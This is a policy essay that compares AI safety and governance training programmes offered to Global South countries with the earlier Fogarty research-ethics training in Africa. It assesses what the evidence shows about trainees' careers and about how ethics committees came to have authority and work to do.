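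*UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) reports that, according to the panel, generative AI had reached 28.8% of working-age people in richer countries but only 16.2% in the Global South by the second quarter of 2026. The panel also found that 83% of members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have a body responsible for AI in the public sector, but only 39% require a risk assessment before a public agency puts a system to use. More than half of the rich countries that might serve as models therefore lack the rule that a training course would presumably recommend, and a poorer country that copied their structure exactly would often get a responsible body but no mandatory risk assessment.

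The panel concluded that countries could sidestep many AI risks by choosing narrower systems, provided effective guardrails were in place for frontier models. This holds for systems that a government picks, such as a crop-disease tool. But choosing narrower systems does little about a cloned voice in an election campaign or a cyberattack on a bank, because the government did not choose the model behind either. In July the panel had warned that poorer nations might be unable to build, inspect or audit the systems they depend on (The Next Web, 2026). Narrow systems help most with the difficulty of building.

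### UNESCO's readiness assessments

UNESCO starts by assessing each participating country. Its member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021, and the agency then wrote a Readiness Assessment Methodology to help governments apply it. Governments volunteer for the assessment, and a national team works with a consultant through a long set of questions about the country's laws, society and culture, economy, science and education, and technical infrastructure. UNESCO publishes the result as a country report with recommendations. Donors, including the European Commission and Japan, have paid for many of the assessments.

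The recipient country supplies information and its officials' time, and gets a report at the end. The questions come from UNESCO and follow its Recommendation, which deals mainly with human rights, fairness, privacy, transparency and the environment. Testing advanced models for dangerous abilities is at most a small part of it. Outside advisers wrote the reports in UNESCO's earlier science-policy missions, but nationals of the country now do much of the work. After the assessment, the government still has to take the expensive steps of passing the law, creating the office and paying its staff.

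### The network of AI safety institutes

The international network of AI safety institutes focuses more on safety than any other official group. Its founding members in November 2024 were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In February 2026 Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, described his country as the only member from the Global South.

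The network resembles a professional association more than a training programme. Member governments pay their own staff to compare testing methods and run joint exercises, in which Kenya has taken part. To learn this way, a country needs people who can already test models. Urvashi Aneja, founder of the Indian research organisation Digital Futures Lab, said at the New Delhi summit that many Global South countries were unlikely to have their own safety institutes in the near term. So the training closest to the norm of testing powerful models goes mostly to the countries that need it least.

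### China's programmes

China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, presented an AI capacity-building action plan at the UN in September 2024 and promised ten training and seminar programmes for developing countries by the end of 2025. Fudan University's centre in Shanghai, which the city government supports, does some of the teaching. Fudan University's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the Geneva launch of a UN-supported AI capacity-building network, describes modules for senior and mid-level officials, researchers and people in industry from the Global South. The subjects include AI ethics, safety governance, capacity building and international cooperation. One of the centre's partners is the Safe AI Forum, which brings scientists together to discuss extreme risks. The centre has also taught industrial uses of AI to trainees from countries in the Belt and Road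 Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure investment abroad. Chinese institutions set the content, and most participants go home after a course.

The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in July 2025, would last longer than a course. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, gives it 37 members and repeats a Chinese estimate that these contain nearly half of the world's land and people. China's stated aim, according to its diplomat Shen Jian in Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026), is equal participation and shared benefits within the UN framework. SESEC sees the organisation as the result of years of strategic effort to build an alternative to existing rules. Most members have limited technical capability,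 and SESEC asks whether they will help to write its standards or in practice adopt Chinese ones. Europe promotes its own standards too, so SESEC has a competing interest, but the question is fair. The number of members besides China that propose text for the first technical standards should help to answer it.

### India's courses and the network launched in New Delhi

India has trained foreign officials since 1964 through its Indian Technical and Economic Cooperation programme (ITEC). Amit Shukla of the foreign ministry said at the February summit that ITEC now offers about 10,000 fully funded places a year, on nearly 400 courses at 100 institutes. Only some of these courses concern AI, though India plans to add more. India pays, Indian institutes decide what to teach, and trainees travel to India. The programme's age is an advantage, because it has outlasted many changes of government and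 does not depend on the current interest in AI.

A separate Global South Network for Trustworthy AI began at the same summit. Its five founders are research and civil-society organisations: Digital Futures Lab, a responsible-AI centre at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio in Brazil and the International Innovation Corps. They announced five projects for the first year. Two would develop multilingual tests and a classification of gender-related harms, a third would help governments with procurement, and the others would improve evaluation methods and examine whether AI health tools serve clinicians. All five concern the safety of systems in use, and the founders chose the topics themselves. Microsoft promised infrastructure and data. The network cannot make a ministry or company use its results, but it could gain influence through procurement,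 since a government can insist on a test before it pays for software.

IIT Madras belongs to both this network and the UN one. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads its centre, noted that several AI safety networks were starting at the same time in Africa, in China and through the UN, and asked them to coordinate. Every network needs people to attend its meetings. If a country has only four people who understand AI evaluation, they may spend most of their time representing it abroad.

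### Britain, Canada and the adoption programmes

Canada's International Development Research Centre began funding AI research in Africa with Sweden in 2020, under the name AI for Development. Britain joined at its AI safety summit in November 2023, announcing an £80 million package with Canada, the Gates Foundation and other partners, including £38 million of its own. The sponsors wanted at least eight responsible-AI laboratories at African universities and sound regulatory frameworks in at least ten countries. The grants run for several years and go largely to African researchers, who propose and carry out projects within themes that the funders set. This design resembles Fogarty's early grants to universities more than a short course does, and it targets institutions directly.

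Programmes to spread the use of AI are larger than those that teach AI safety and governance. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) are starting their AI 10 Billion Initiative in five countries (Whitehead, 2026, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*). The bank projects that broad adoption of AI could add up to $1 trillion to Africa's economy (UNDP, 2026). Gains like these are easier to explain to a finance minister than the benefits of a review office that prevents accidents.

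Large training figures can refer to short, basic courses. Saudi Arabia's Women Elevate programme, run from a UNESCO-linked centre, plans to train 25,000 women around the world in three years. Learners take 26 hours of online teaching over five or six weeks and earn a basic AI certificate from Microsoft. In the first year, 29,000 women registered and 6,000 from 86 countries completed the course. That is about a fifth, so the 89% completion rate the organisers report must refer to a smaller group than those who registered. More than 300 women in Kenya's foreign ministry have taken a version for public servants. The course may help many people at work, but it is too short to train a regulator, whereas Fogarty's trainees studied for one to two years.

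### What governments asked for

AI became a main subject at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) reports that Bangladesh's foreign minister counted 128 delegations that raised it, up from five delegations four years earlier. UN News counted 135 leaders, in an article carried by Global Issues as *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The speakers mostly asked for access to technology and a say in making the rules, and seldom for safety training specifically.

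Governments have taken such different positions on AI at the UN that a single syllabus would be hard to fit to all of them. The Democratic Republic of Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries should not simply receive norms that they had little part in creating. Her prime minister supported the proposed fund. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects other positions. Bangladesh wanted technology transfer, skills and affordable access. South Africa asked for an African stake in the rules and tied this to the minerals that the industry needs. India defended each nation's right to develop its own models. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, objected to an approach centred on risk: "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Argentina promised not to regulate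 in advance.

Pakistan took a middle position on whether companies should slow the development of the most capable models until safety methods catch up, as some researchers and governments want. Finland and Norway had just launched a call, supported by 22 leaders, for testing before release and independent evaluation. Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, said that his government took calls to pace frontier AI seriously, but "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He feared that a few countries or companies would control who could use the technology.

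Whether he is right depends on which slows down, development or access. If the leading companies postpone training larger models, everyone else gains time to catch up and prepare. If they keep building models but restrict who may use them, the gap widens. A safety course that recommends tighter control of models without distinguishing these cases will sound to some students like an argument for preserving the sponsor's lead.

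In Bridgetown, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados agreed with an interviewer that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off an AI company's models in an emergency, and she wanted it to be a condition of sale. Her demand fits the procurement work of the Global South network. It is narrow enough for a small state to write into a contract, although a supplier could refuse to sell.

### Stated aims and suspected interests

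Every sponsor describes its offer as help, and most also gain from it. Guterres said that the fund would benefit the companies that build AI as well as poorer countries, which is a reasonable pitch to donors but also a reason for suspicion. Microsoft's vice chair, Brad Smith, told the Bridgetown summit that AI was in some ways moving faster than safety, but he also wanted AI to spread faster, especially in the Global South. Microsoft sells the software, certifies the Saudi programme's graduates and supports the New Delhi network. French President Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before entering markets, which is closer to coercion than to teaching. The UN also has an interest, since Guterres insists that it alone has the legitimacy to lead.

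In their *Joint statement* (2026), the civil-society groups Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance asked the Geneva Dialogue for an approach to AI led by the Global South and centred on human rights and environmental limits. According to CADE, the Forum has also proposed a global public computing facility modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. Kenya's Thigo questioned the usual north-south division, saying that the global north of AI consists of "two countries and a few companies".

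A course can be useful even if its sponsor has an interest in it, because a trainee who learns to measure a model's error rate in Swahili can use the method on any company's product. Whether the course lets trainees test the sponsor's own systems and publish bad results is more revealing than the sponsor's interest.

| Supplier | Who pays | Who sets the content | How long it lasts | What the recipient must do | Safety or adoption |
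|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | The UN and its members | Panel members; governments at the Dialogue | Three-year terms; two days a year | Send delegates | Both, as evidence and debate |
| UN network of centres | Members, from their own resources | Members, through offer sheets | Open-ended | Nominate an institution and sign the framework | Both |
| Proposed global fund | Voluntary donors; $3 billion sought | Still to settle | Still to settle | Possibly reach agreed results before payment | Mainly basic capacity |
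| UNESCO assessments | UNESCO and donors | UNESCO, with a national team | One assessment | Volunteer, and supply staff and information | Ethics and governance |
| AI safety institutes' network | Each member government | Members' technical staff | Open-ended | Have people who can test models | Almost wholly safety |
| China | Chinese public bodies | Chinese institutions | Short courses; standing membership of the new organisation | Attend, or join | Both |
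| India's ITEC places | Indian government | Indian institutes | One course | Travel to India | Mostly other subjects; some AI |
| Global South Network for Trustworthy AI | Founders and partners, with support from Microsoft | Research groups in the Global South | First projects run for a year | Take part in research | Safety of systems in use |
| Britain and Canada's AI for Development | Both governments, the Gates Foundation and others | Funders set themes; researchers propose projects | Several years | Apply and carry out the research | Both, with regulation as one aim |
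| Saudi Arabia's Women Elevate | Saudi sponsors | The Saudi centre, with a Microsoft certificate | 26 hours over five or six weeks | Study online | Mostly adoption |

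## What training did for the people trained

The first Fogarty trainees finished more than twenty years ago, and researchers have since surveyed them, counted their papers and asked their teachers what became of them.

### What the Fogarty money paid for

The Fogarty International Center awarded more than $40 million for research-ethics training in poorer countries between 2000 and 2012, nearly half of it for sub-Saharan Africa, according to *The features and qualities of online training modules in research ethics* (Ntseane, Ali and colleagues, 2019). *Research Ethics Capacity Building in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Ndebele, Wassenaar and colleagues, 2014) gives a lower figure from a Fogarty official of about $33 million, including $13 million for the region. Ndebele and colleagues thought this was an underestimate because other Fogarty programmes, on AIDS and on medical education, also taught some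 research ethics. By either estimate, Fogarty spent far more than other funders. The European partnership for clinical trials put about $4 million into African ethics projects between 2005 and 2011, and the Wellcome Trust spent about £1.2 million in the region from 2007.

Ndebele and colleagues reviewed nine programmes that taught people from sub-Saharan Africa for at least three months towards a certificate, diploma or degree. By 2012 these programmes had trained 275 people from 19 of the region's 49 countries. More than half came from South Africa (76) and Nigeria (72), which both hosted programmes. The regional budget works out at roughly $50,000 to $70,000 per person trained, but it also paid for new curricula and for workshops that reached over 300 others.

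Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore took about three people a year from anywhere in Africa until 2010, when it began recruiting through partner institutions. The trainees spent six months at the university taking graduate courses in ethics and research methods. They also sat in on four to six ethics committee meetings and wrote a 40-page protocol for a project of their own, according to Relias Media's *Bioethics training program for Africans helps professionals bring expertise home*. They then returned home with a small grant and carried out the project over six months under a mentor. Many chose to train their colleagues.

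The South African programmes required less time abroad. The University of Cape Town taught a one-year diploma in three two-week blocks, and 97 mid-career professionals from nine countries took it. The universities of Pretoria and KwaZulu-Natal set up Africa's first master's programme in research ethics. Students did ten months of modular coursework, practical work with ethics committees, two short courses in the United States and a dissertation on a problem at their home institution. Between 2007 and 2020, 45 students from 13 countries graduated from the master's programme, according to Essack, Ndebele and colleagues (2025), in *Health Research Ethics in Southern Africa*.

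Cape Town was the only one of the nine programmes that recruited more women than men (58% were women). Ndebele and colleagues think this is probably because it required only six weeks on campus, since mid-career women with families often cannot leave home for the six months or more that other programmes required.

### A survey of 171 trainees

In 2011 Fogarty invited proposals to evaluate its first ten years. Kass, Ali and colleagues (2016) reported the main results in *Bioethics training programmes for Africa*. They worked at Johns Hopkins, which ran one of the ten programmes under review, and Fogarty paid for the study.

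The evaluators got the names of 257 former trainees from an NIH database and the programme directors. Three had died and one had no valid address. In 2013 the other 253 each received an email from their former programme director and another from the evaluators, and 171 (67.6%) completed the online survey. On average, respondents had started training at 40 and answered the survey about six years later. When they started, 43% already held a medical degree or a doctorate, and about half had sat on an ethics committee.

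The survey asked respondents what they had done before training and then put the same questions about the years since.

| Respondents who had | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Served on an ethics committee | 49% | 77% |
| Spent at least half their working time on bioethics | 22% | 53% |
| Spent none of their working time on bioethics | 40% | 6% |
| Published a paper on any subject | 51% | 66% |
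| Published more than two papers | 42% | 57% |
| Held a leadership role (women) | 53.5% | 79.1% |
| Held a leadership role (men) | 68.7% | 79.8% |

After training, 59% of respondents had been members of an ethics committee, 17% had chaired one and 20% had worked on a committee's staff. More respondents than before training had also taught bioethics, mentored others, worked as investigators on research grants and joined national or international bodies concerned with bioethics. Women caught up with men in leadership but not in publishing. After training, 36.6% of men and 15.5% of women had published six or more papers. The share of respondents who taught courses of any kind rose only slightly, and chance could explain the increase.

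For the yes-or-no questions, the evaluators used McNemar's test, which compares the number of people who changed from no to yes with the number who changed from yes to no. If the group's answers had not changed overall, the two numbers should be about equal. A significant result therefore means that the group's answers changed, whatever the cause.

Kass and colleagues then used complete answers from 146 trainees to estimate how seven outcomes, such as holding a leadership role, teaching ethics or serving on a committee, depended on the trainee's background and the features of the course. The best predictor of what trainees did after the course was usually whether they had done it before. Those who had already served on an ethics committee had about 22 times the odds of a committee role after training, compared with those who had not. Having a PhD made no significant difference to any outcome.

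Some course features were associated with particular outcomes. Trainees who had watched a committee at work had more than eight times the odds of a committee role later, and those who had done a practical project had nearly six times the odds. Trainees who earned a master's degree were more likely to teach ethics but less likely to sit on a committee. Kass and colleagues describe them as one-sixth as likely, but their figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the gap when an outcome is common. For example, if 75 of every 100 trainees without the degree later served on a committee (odds of 3 to 1), one-sixth of those odds would mean about 33 of every 100 with the degree, which is less than half as many. Some programmes gave degrees and others did not, so the difference may also reflect whom each programme recruited.

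No single factor predicted success across all seven outcomes. The evaluators made more than a hundred estimates, and five or six would look significant by chance alone, so the weaker associations deserve little trust. They advised future sponsors that no one type of trainee had proved more productive than the rest.

### How much of the change came from the training

Kass and colleagues had no comparison group and acknowledge they cannot say how much of the change the training caused. The programmes chose people for their promise, and many would have done well without the training. The odds of holding a leadership role rose by about a third with each year since the start of training. This could reflect a slow effect of the training or ordinary seniority, since people in their forties tend to get promoted.

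The move into bioethics is harder to explain by age. Doctors and scientists do not usually start spending half their time on ethics in mid-career, and the share of trainees doing so more than doubled. But people who apply for a year of ethics training have already decided to move in that direction and might have found another route. The training probably caused a good part of the shift, but nobody can say how much. A fairer test would have compared trainees with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

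The answers were also self-reported. Some respondents had to recall their activities from more than ten years earlier, and the request came partly from the person who had run their course, which favours generous answers. Two thirds named the Fogarty training as the greatest influence on their success in research ethics, while 7% named supportive supervisors. Only one regretted enrolling, although about a quarter wished the training had focused more on Africa.

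The 82 people who did not reply may have been more likely than respondents to have left the field or lost touch with it. About 132 respondents, or 77%, had served on an ethics committee after training. If none of the 82 others had, the share among all 253 people would be 52%. That is an extreme assumption, and the true figure is probably much nearer to 77%, but the survey alone cannot narrow the range.

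Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by counting publications themselves. *Impact of the Fogarty Training Program on Trainee and Institutional Research Capacity* (Dhumal, DeLuca and colleagues, 2020) did this for a different Fogarty scheme, which taught research on HIV and tuberculosis to 21 faculty members at a government medical college in Pune, India. The evaluators searched PubMed, a public index of medical papers, for each trainee's name. The 21 had contributed to 18 papers in the five years before the scheme and 49 in the five years after it began. Papers with a trainee as first author, usually the person who did most of the work, rose only from 8 to 11, so most of the growth came from joining other people's papers. Asking trainees whether they had published would not have revealed this. This study had no comparison group either.

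Ali, Hyder and Kass (2012), in *Research ethics capacity development in Africa*, credited the first 28 Johns Hopkins trainees with 105 bioethics publications, 33 grants and 48 courses taught. That is an average of fewer than four publications and fewer than two courses per trainee over nine years, though some trainees had only recently finished. The record is respectable for people with other jobs, but not remarkable.

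### What people learn in three days

Most other agencies that taught research ethics in Africa in those years paid for short courses. The best-documented one was a three-day workshop that the University of Ibadan in Nigeria ran three times between December 2003 and February 2004 for the staff of its medical college. Each round had 21 hours of lectures, questions and case discussions. Ajuwon and Kass (2008), in *Outcome of a research ethics training workshop among clinicians and scientists*, tested participants on the first morning, on the last afternoon and again a month later. Of the 133 people who attended, 97 took the first two tests and 59 returned the third.

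The workshop quickly taught participants to name the three principles of the Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of research ethics: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice. At the start, participants named an average of 0.67 principles, and none mentioned respect for persons. The average was 2.25 by the last afternoon and 2.19 a month later. Knowledge of how ethics committees work rose only slightly, from 6.05 to 6.29 out of 7, because it was already high.

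Applying the principles was harder. Participants read seven statements and said which principle each expressed. On average, they got 2.64 right before the workshop and 3.05 after it, still less than half. On two of the seven, fewer people answered correctly afterwards. One of these put the protection of research participants above the pursuit of new knowledge, and the share who linked it to respect for persons fell from 31% to 16%.

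The test may be partly at fault. The marking scheme put the protection of prisoners and children under beneficence, but the Belmont Report puts the protection of people with limited autonomy under respect for persons, so a participant who had read the report closely could lose a mark. In any case, a good score shows only that someone remembers the material. One person whom Ajuwon and Kass interviewed beforehand hoped the workshop would improve the protocols that staff sent to the ethics committee, but Ajuwon and Kass did not compare protocols from before and after.

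Online courses reach more people at a lower cost, but their sponsors usually learn even less about the effects. Ntseane and colleagues reviewed ten such courses for the University of Botswana. The university received over 800 research proposals in 2013 and did not require researchers to take ethics training before applying for review. One American course takes about three hours and awards a certificate to anyone who scores 70% on each quiz. A free course had already certified 148 people in Botswana. The reviewers rated each course's content, layout and relevance, and 20 staff, students and committee members discussed which would suit the university. These are sensible ways to choose a course, but they do not show whether researchers with certificates treat participants any differently.

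### Staying, and finding work in ethics

Of the 171 Fogarty trainees who answered the survey, 160 (94%) lived in the same country as when they joined. If all 82 people who did not reply had emigrated, the figure would still be 63%. The programmes recruited people of about 40 who already had careers at home, and this probably did as much to keep them there as anything they learned. Essack and colleagues report, from the programme's own tracking, that most of the KwaZulu-Natal master's graduates now hold influential positions in research ethics "in Africa and in the United States". They do not say how many are in each place.

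Trainees who stayed in the country did not always work in ethics. According to Ndebele and colleagues, many returned to their old positions, and a few did very little ethics work. In many African settings research ethics was still part-time work added to a job in medicine or teaching. Some institutions did create posts, such as an ethics committee administrator in Botswana and a regulator in Zimbabwe. A decade later, in a paper about Uganda, Kiwanuka and colleagues still described the employment of bioethics graduates as a problem in some countries.

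Trainees who did find a role often had trouble using what they had learned. At some institutions, senior professors without suitable training traditionally headed the ethics committee, and tension over status arose when a junior colleague returned with a diploma in the subject. Daily work left little time for ethics projects, which home institutions had little money to support. In Pune, 17 of the 21 trainees were still at the college in 2019, yet Dhumal and colleagues concluded that the gains would not last unless the college gave its staff protected time for research.

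Ndebele and colleagues took much of their evidence from the grant documents and annual reports of programme directors, several of whom co-wrote the paper. They warn that directors may have overstated their successes and understated their difficulties. The problems that directors reported are therefore easier to believe than the achievements.

Programmes tried several remedies. Many began to require a letter of commitment from the applicant's employer. Two gave every returning trainee a small grant to start work at home, and a third gave grants to some. In 2018, Mbarara University in Uganda added a research ethics track to its existing master's degree in public health. Kiwanuka and colleagues wanted graduates to be competitive on the job market, and hospitals and ministries already hire people with public health degrees. The first round aimed to produce 12 graduates from the track and give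 short-course training to at least 525 people. If ethics remains part-time work, this design looks more realistic than a degree in ethics alone.

The trainees' new careers do not by themselves show that research participants were treated better. After five years of the Johns Hopkins programme, Hyder, Harrison and colleagues (2007) judged in *A case study of research ethics capacity development in Africa* that it had succeeded in teaching and motivating its trainees, but that its effect on research ethics in Africa "remains to be seen". The 2016 survey covered only the trainees, so it could not show whether the treatment of participants had improved.

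### AI safety fellowships in Africa

Small non-profits do much of the longer AI safety training for individuals in Africa, and they select much younger people than Fogarty did. One of the better documented programmes is the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, which AI Safety South Africa ran in Cape Town from January to April 2026. Fellows studied how AI systems and people can cooperate when their interests differ. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, ten fellows took part, about 1% of applicants. They worked with mentors from Google DeepMind, MIT and other institutions. One designed a test of whether AI agents can identify when it is appropriate to share private information.

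The fellows came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland, so only some of them were likely to strengthen African institutions directly. In their funding appeal, Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, the organisers said they wanted to create pathways for African talent and to make Cape Town a global centre for AI safety and an alternative for researchers who cannot easily get British or American visas. Each place cost about $20,500, nearly half of it for the fellow's stipend. The foundation's June announcement describes the research and a closing event for more than 80 guests. It does not mention the fellows' next jobs, but it would have been early to expect that after two months.

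In the same appeal, AI Safety South Africa said that its founder had already helped at least ten people make major career moves into AI safety, including a software engineer at BlueDot Impact, a British organisation that runs AI safety courses, and a fellow at MATS, a large AI safety research fellowship. The organisation had also hosted two introductory courses with more than 100 participants each. It does not say how many people the ten were drawn from or where they now live, so readers cannot work out a success rate or tell whether the ten stayed in South Africa.

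The ILINA Program in Kenya combines a seminar with mentored research for recent African graduates. In Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, it asked for money to pay each fellow $12,000 and cited a "creditable record" of helping Africans join leading fellowships and AI governance organisations, but gave no figures. Tech Policy Press' *Gathoni Ireri* describes one junior scholar who is also a research assistant at the University of Cape Town. The programme's coordinator, Cecil Abungu, studied law in Nairobi and at Harvard and is now a doctoral student at Cambridge, according to LawAI's *Cecil Abungu*. Careers like these can be valuable to Kenya whether or not people move abroad, but two profiles are too few to show how common they are.

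ILINA's research topics suggest that it is training advocates as well as analysts. The ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* lists as one topic how to make governments in the Global South more concerned about existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, this is work for norm entrepreneurs. Counting how many trainees take government jobs would miss much of it.

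The closest thing to an evaluation comes from Condor Camp, whose organisers surveyed participants before and after a student camp in South Africa in November 2024. They reported the results on Manifund, a website where donors support small projects. Of the 24 participants, a third applied for entry-level positions, including a fellowship at the AI company Anthropic. All of these applicants passed the first screening, and 8% of participants, or about two people, reached later stages. Six participants founded the first AI safety groups at the universities of the Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch. The number who saw a lack of knowledge as a barrier to entering the field fell from 15 to 8, while the number worried about funding rose from 5 to 10. The percentages in the report imply 25 respondents, one more than attended, an error that an outside evaluator would catch.

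Participants may have become more worried about money because they had come to understand the field better. In Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), Grace Chege, a junior research scholar at ILINA, listed the lack of funding for AI safety in Africa among the main obstacles. The UCT AI Initiative's *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* reports that no African country has a dedicated AI safety institute, although Kenya belongs to the international network. A doctor who trained in research ethics could return to a hospital, but a 24-year-old who has learned to test language models may have no equivalent employer at home.

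Many of the next steps open to trainees are abroad. AI Safety Hub Nigeria plans groups at four to six universities in its first year, partly to help people apply to global programmes, and it wants formal ties with MATS, Anthropic's fellowship and a programme in Cambridge. The Global AI Safety Fellowship 2025 offers placements of three to six months in the United States, Britain or Canada, according to a listing on andpurpose.world. Whether a graduate who stays abroad counts as a success depends on the sponsor's aim. A Nigerian researcher in a London laboratory may be an excellent result if the aim is to reduce the danger from advanced AI anywhere, and Nigeria would share in the benefit. But if the aim is a Nigerian body that can examine AI systems, that body has lost a recruit. The fellowships' published results do not include how many alumni moved, so they do not separate the two cases.

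Courses for officials are closer to what Fogarty did, because officials already have posts. In February 2026, 55 policymakers and institutional leaders from 22 African countries completed a four-month AI literacy fellowship run by the OpenSchool Initiative, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). Their later work would be especially worth following, but so far only the number of graduates has been reported. Similarly, the *Impact & Outcomes* page of a safety project at the University of Cape Town lists training for "20+ researchers from 7+ countries" (UCT AI Initiative).

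There appear to be no published figures on what AI safety or governance trainees in Latin America and Asia did after their training. Counting those who went into the field would first require some agreement on which jobs qualify. Maia Levy Daniel of the Trust and Safety Foundation, speaking on the same Brookings panel as Chege, said that AI safety had no clear definition in Latin America and no perfect translation into Spanish.

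Richer programmes have not solved the problem either. MATS, which takes about 120 fellows in each cohort, surveyed its alumni in 2025 and got 123 replies from people in many cohorts. According to the analysis of that survey, the replies lean heavily towards engaged and successful alumni, who were giving their own opinion of what the programme did for them. The Fogarty survey was better, despite its faults, because the evaluators began with a list of everyone eligible and could report what share had answered.

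AI programmes could start such lists now at little cost, and the more competitive ones could also provide the comparison group that the Fogarty evaluators lacked. The Cape Town fellowship turned away about a thousand applicants, and the best of them were probably nearly as strong as the ten it accepted. If the organisers contacted the ten fellows and the next twenty applicants on the ranking every two years, with their permission, they would have a rough but useful measure of what three months of training had changed.

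## How ethics committees gained a mandate and work to do

Many ethics committees in poorer countries are older than the Fogarty programme. Committees in Thailand and Uganda approved AZT trials in the 1990s, and about half of the trainees who answered the 2013 survey had sat on a committee before their course began. The training therefore probably staffed and improved more committees than it created. National law and demand from foreign funders, drug regulators and journals also helped turn trained people into standing committees.

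### What foreign funders, regulators and journals required

The Common Rule, so called because many US federal agencies adopted the same text, requires an institutional review board to approve any study on people that a federal agency conducts or funds, anywhere in the world. Before a university in Zambia, for example, can take part in an NIH-funded trial, it must file a Federalwide Assurance with the US Department of Health and Human Services, promising to follow recognised ethical standards and to submit the research to a committee registered with the department.

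The rule also requires the committee to have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and somebody with no other tie to the institution. The committee can approve a study, demand changes, refuse it, or suspend it later. University officials can stop a study that the committee has approved, but they cannot authorise one that it has refused. In a country without a research law, this clause could give a committee more power over a senior professor than any local regulation does.

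The department can enforce all this by suspending an institution's assurance, which stops its federal research on people. In 2001 it suspended Johns Hopkins's assurance for several days after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study. Johns Hopkins soon became one of the main trainers of African ethicists.

Under the rule, a foreign university can arrange to use a registered committee elsewhere instead of having its own. But international guidelines recommend review in the host country as well as the sponsor's.

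Drug regulators added a commercial reason to have ethics committees. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts data from a foreign trial run outside its permit system only if the trial followed good clinical practice, which includes prior approval by an independent ethics committee. A company that hopes to sell a drug in the United States therefore needs a working committee for every trial site. *Evaluating institutional capacity for research ethics in Africa* (Hyder, Zafar and colleagues, 2013) cites an estimate that the number of FDA-regulated investigators based outside the United States had grown by 15% a year since 2002, a rate that doubles the number every five years.

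Medical journals have a weaker requirement that covers more studies. The leading ones ask authors to state whether a committee reviewed their study. Where no committee exists, they accept a statement that the authors followed the Declaration of Helsinki. The American rule does not cover a student who pays for a small survey out of a scholarship, but the student may still need a committee's letter to publish.

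These requirements brought committees cases to review and gave their refusals some force. They also let committees charge for review, and many now bill companies while charging students little or nothing.

Through NIH, the American government both set ethics requirements for research and paid to teach people how to meet them. Fogarty International Center notes in its description of the programme that NIH-supported research must comply with US ethics regulations, and that its training equips graduates to review such research properly. Between 2000 and 2024, Fogarty made 71 awards and supported 1,298 long-term trainees from 107 countries.

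### Johns Hopkins turns to universities

In 2010 the Johns Hopkins programme, which had until then trained individuals, began working with whole universities. Hyder and colleagues, who ran the programme, thought most training had focused on individuals and committees and neglected the institution around them, including its policies, its budget and what it taught its students.

Under the new terms, Johns Hopkins trained two people from a partner university for a year and two more for a month. It also taught a yearly workshop on the partner's campus with local staff and former trainees, and advised the university's leaders on how to fit ethics review into their organisation. The first three partners were the University of Botswana, the University of Zambia and Makerere University in Uganda.

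The four universities then formed the African Bioethics Consortium. Essack and colleagues report that its leaders met online every month and in person once a year, and that each African university wrote and carried out a strategic plan for bioethics. Together, the universities won extra Fogarty money to develop a tool for finding out what ethics committees need, and they tried it out in Zambia and Botswana. The consortium also helped its African members apply, in their own names, for three more research-ethics programmes, which Fogarty and the European partnership for clinical trials funded.

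Essack and colleagues, several of whom ran the programmes they describe, credit the consortium with a deep impact on all its members. The difficulties they report are more informative than this praise. The university leaders had many other duties, and some trainees were slow to finish their projects, partly because they had never written a bioethics paper. In response, the programme offered a month of training to senior managers. This makes sense if a committee's main shortage is its members' time, because a dean, unlike a bioethicist, can reduce a member's teaching.

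### What the evaluators found in Botswana

The first partner was the University of Botswana, which had about 15,700 students and 800 academic staff. The Johns Hopkins team assessed it between March and December 2010, adapting a tool that Sweden's aid agency had designed for judging charities. The tool scores an organisation from 1 to 7 in eight areas: its aims, its structure, whether it carries out its plans, whether its activities match its aims, its staff's skills, its finances and administration, its relations with the people it serves, and the national rules it works under.

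The team made two visits, read the university's policies and gave its leaders a 194-question survey. They also held two interviews and four group discussions with 18 committee members, researchers, research staff and graduate students. The team then agreed on a score for each area. Three university officials, including the head of the research office, scored the same areas separately so that the two sides could discuss any differences.

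The outside team judged the university strong on aims, structure, implementation and relevance, and weaker on finance, relations with the people it served and the national environment. Hyder and colleagues caution that such scores depend on who does the scoring and when, and should not be used to compare universities.

The committee had existed formally for more than five years but had worked properly for only about two. In its early years it met only twice a year, and some members called it "unconscious". By 2009 it was reviewing 50 proposals a year. It was on the American register, and the university held a Federalwide Assurance.

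The committee had 12 members, none of them a clinician. They were unpaid and said heavy teaching loads left them too little time to review properly. The university spent about 1.5% of its annual budget on supporting research, which the evaluators had not seen reported from any other African institution, but the committee had no budget of its own.

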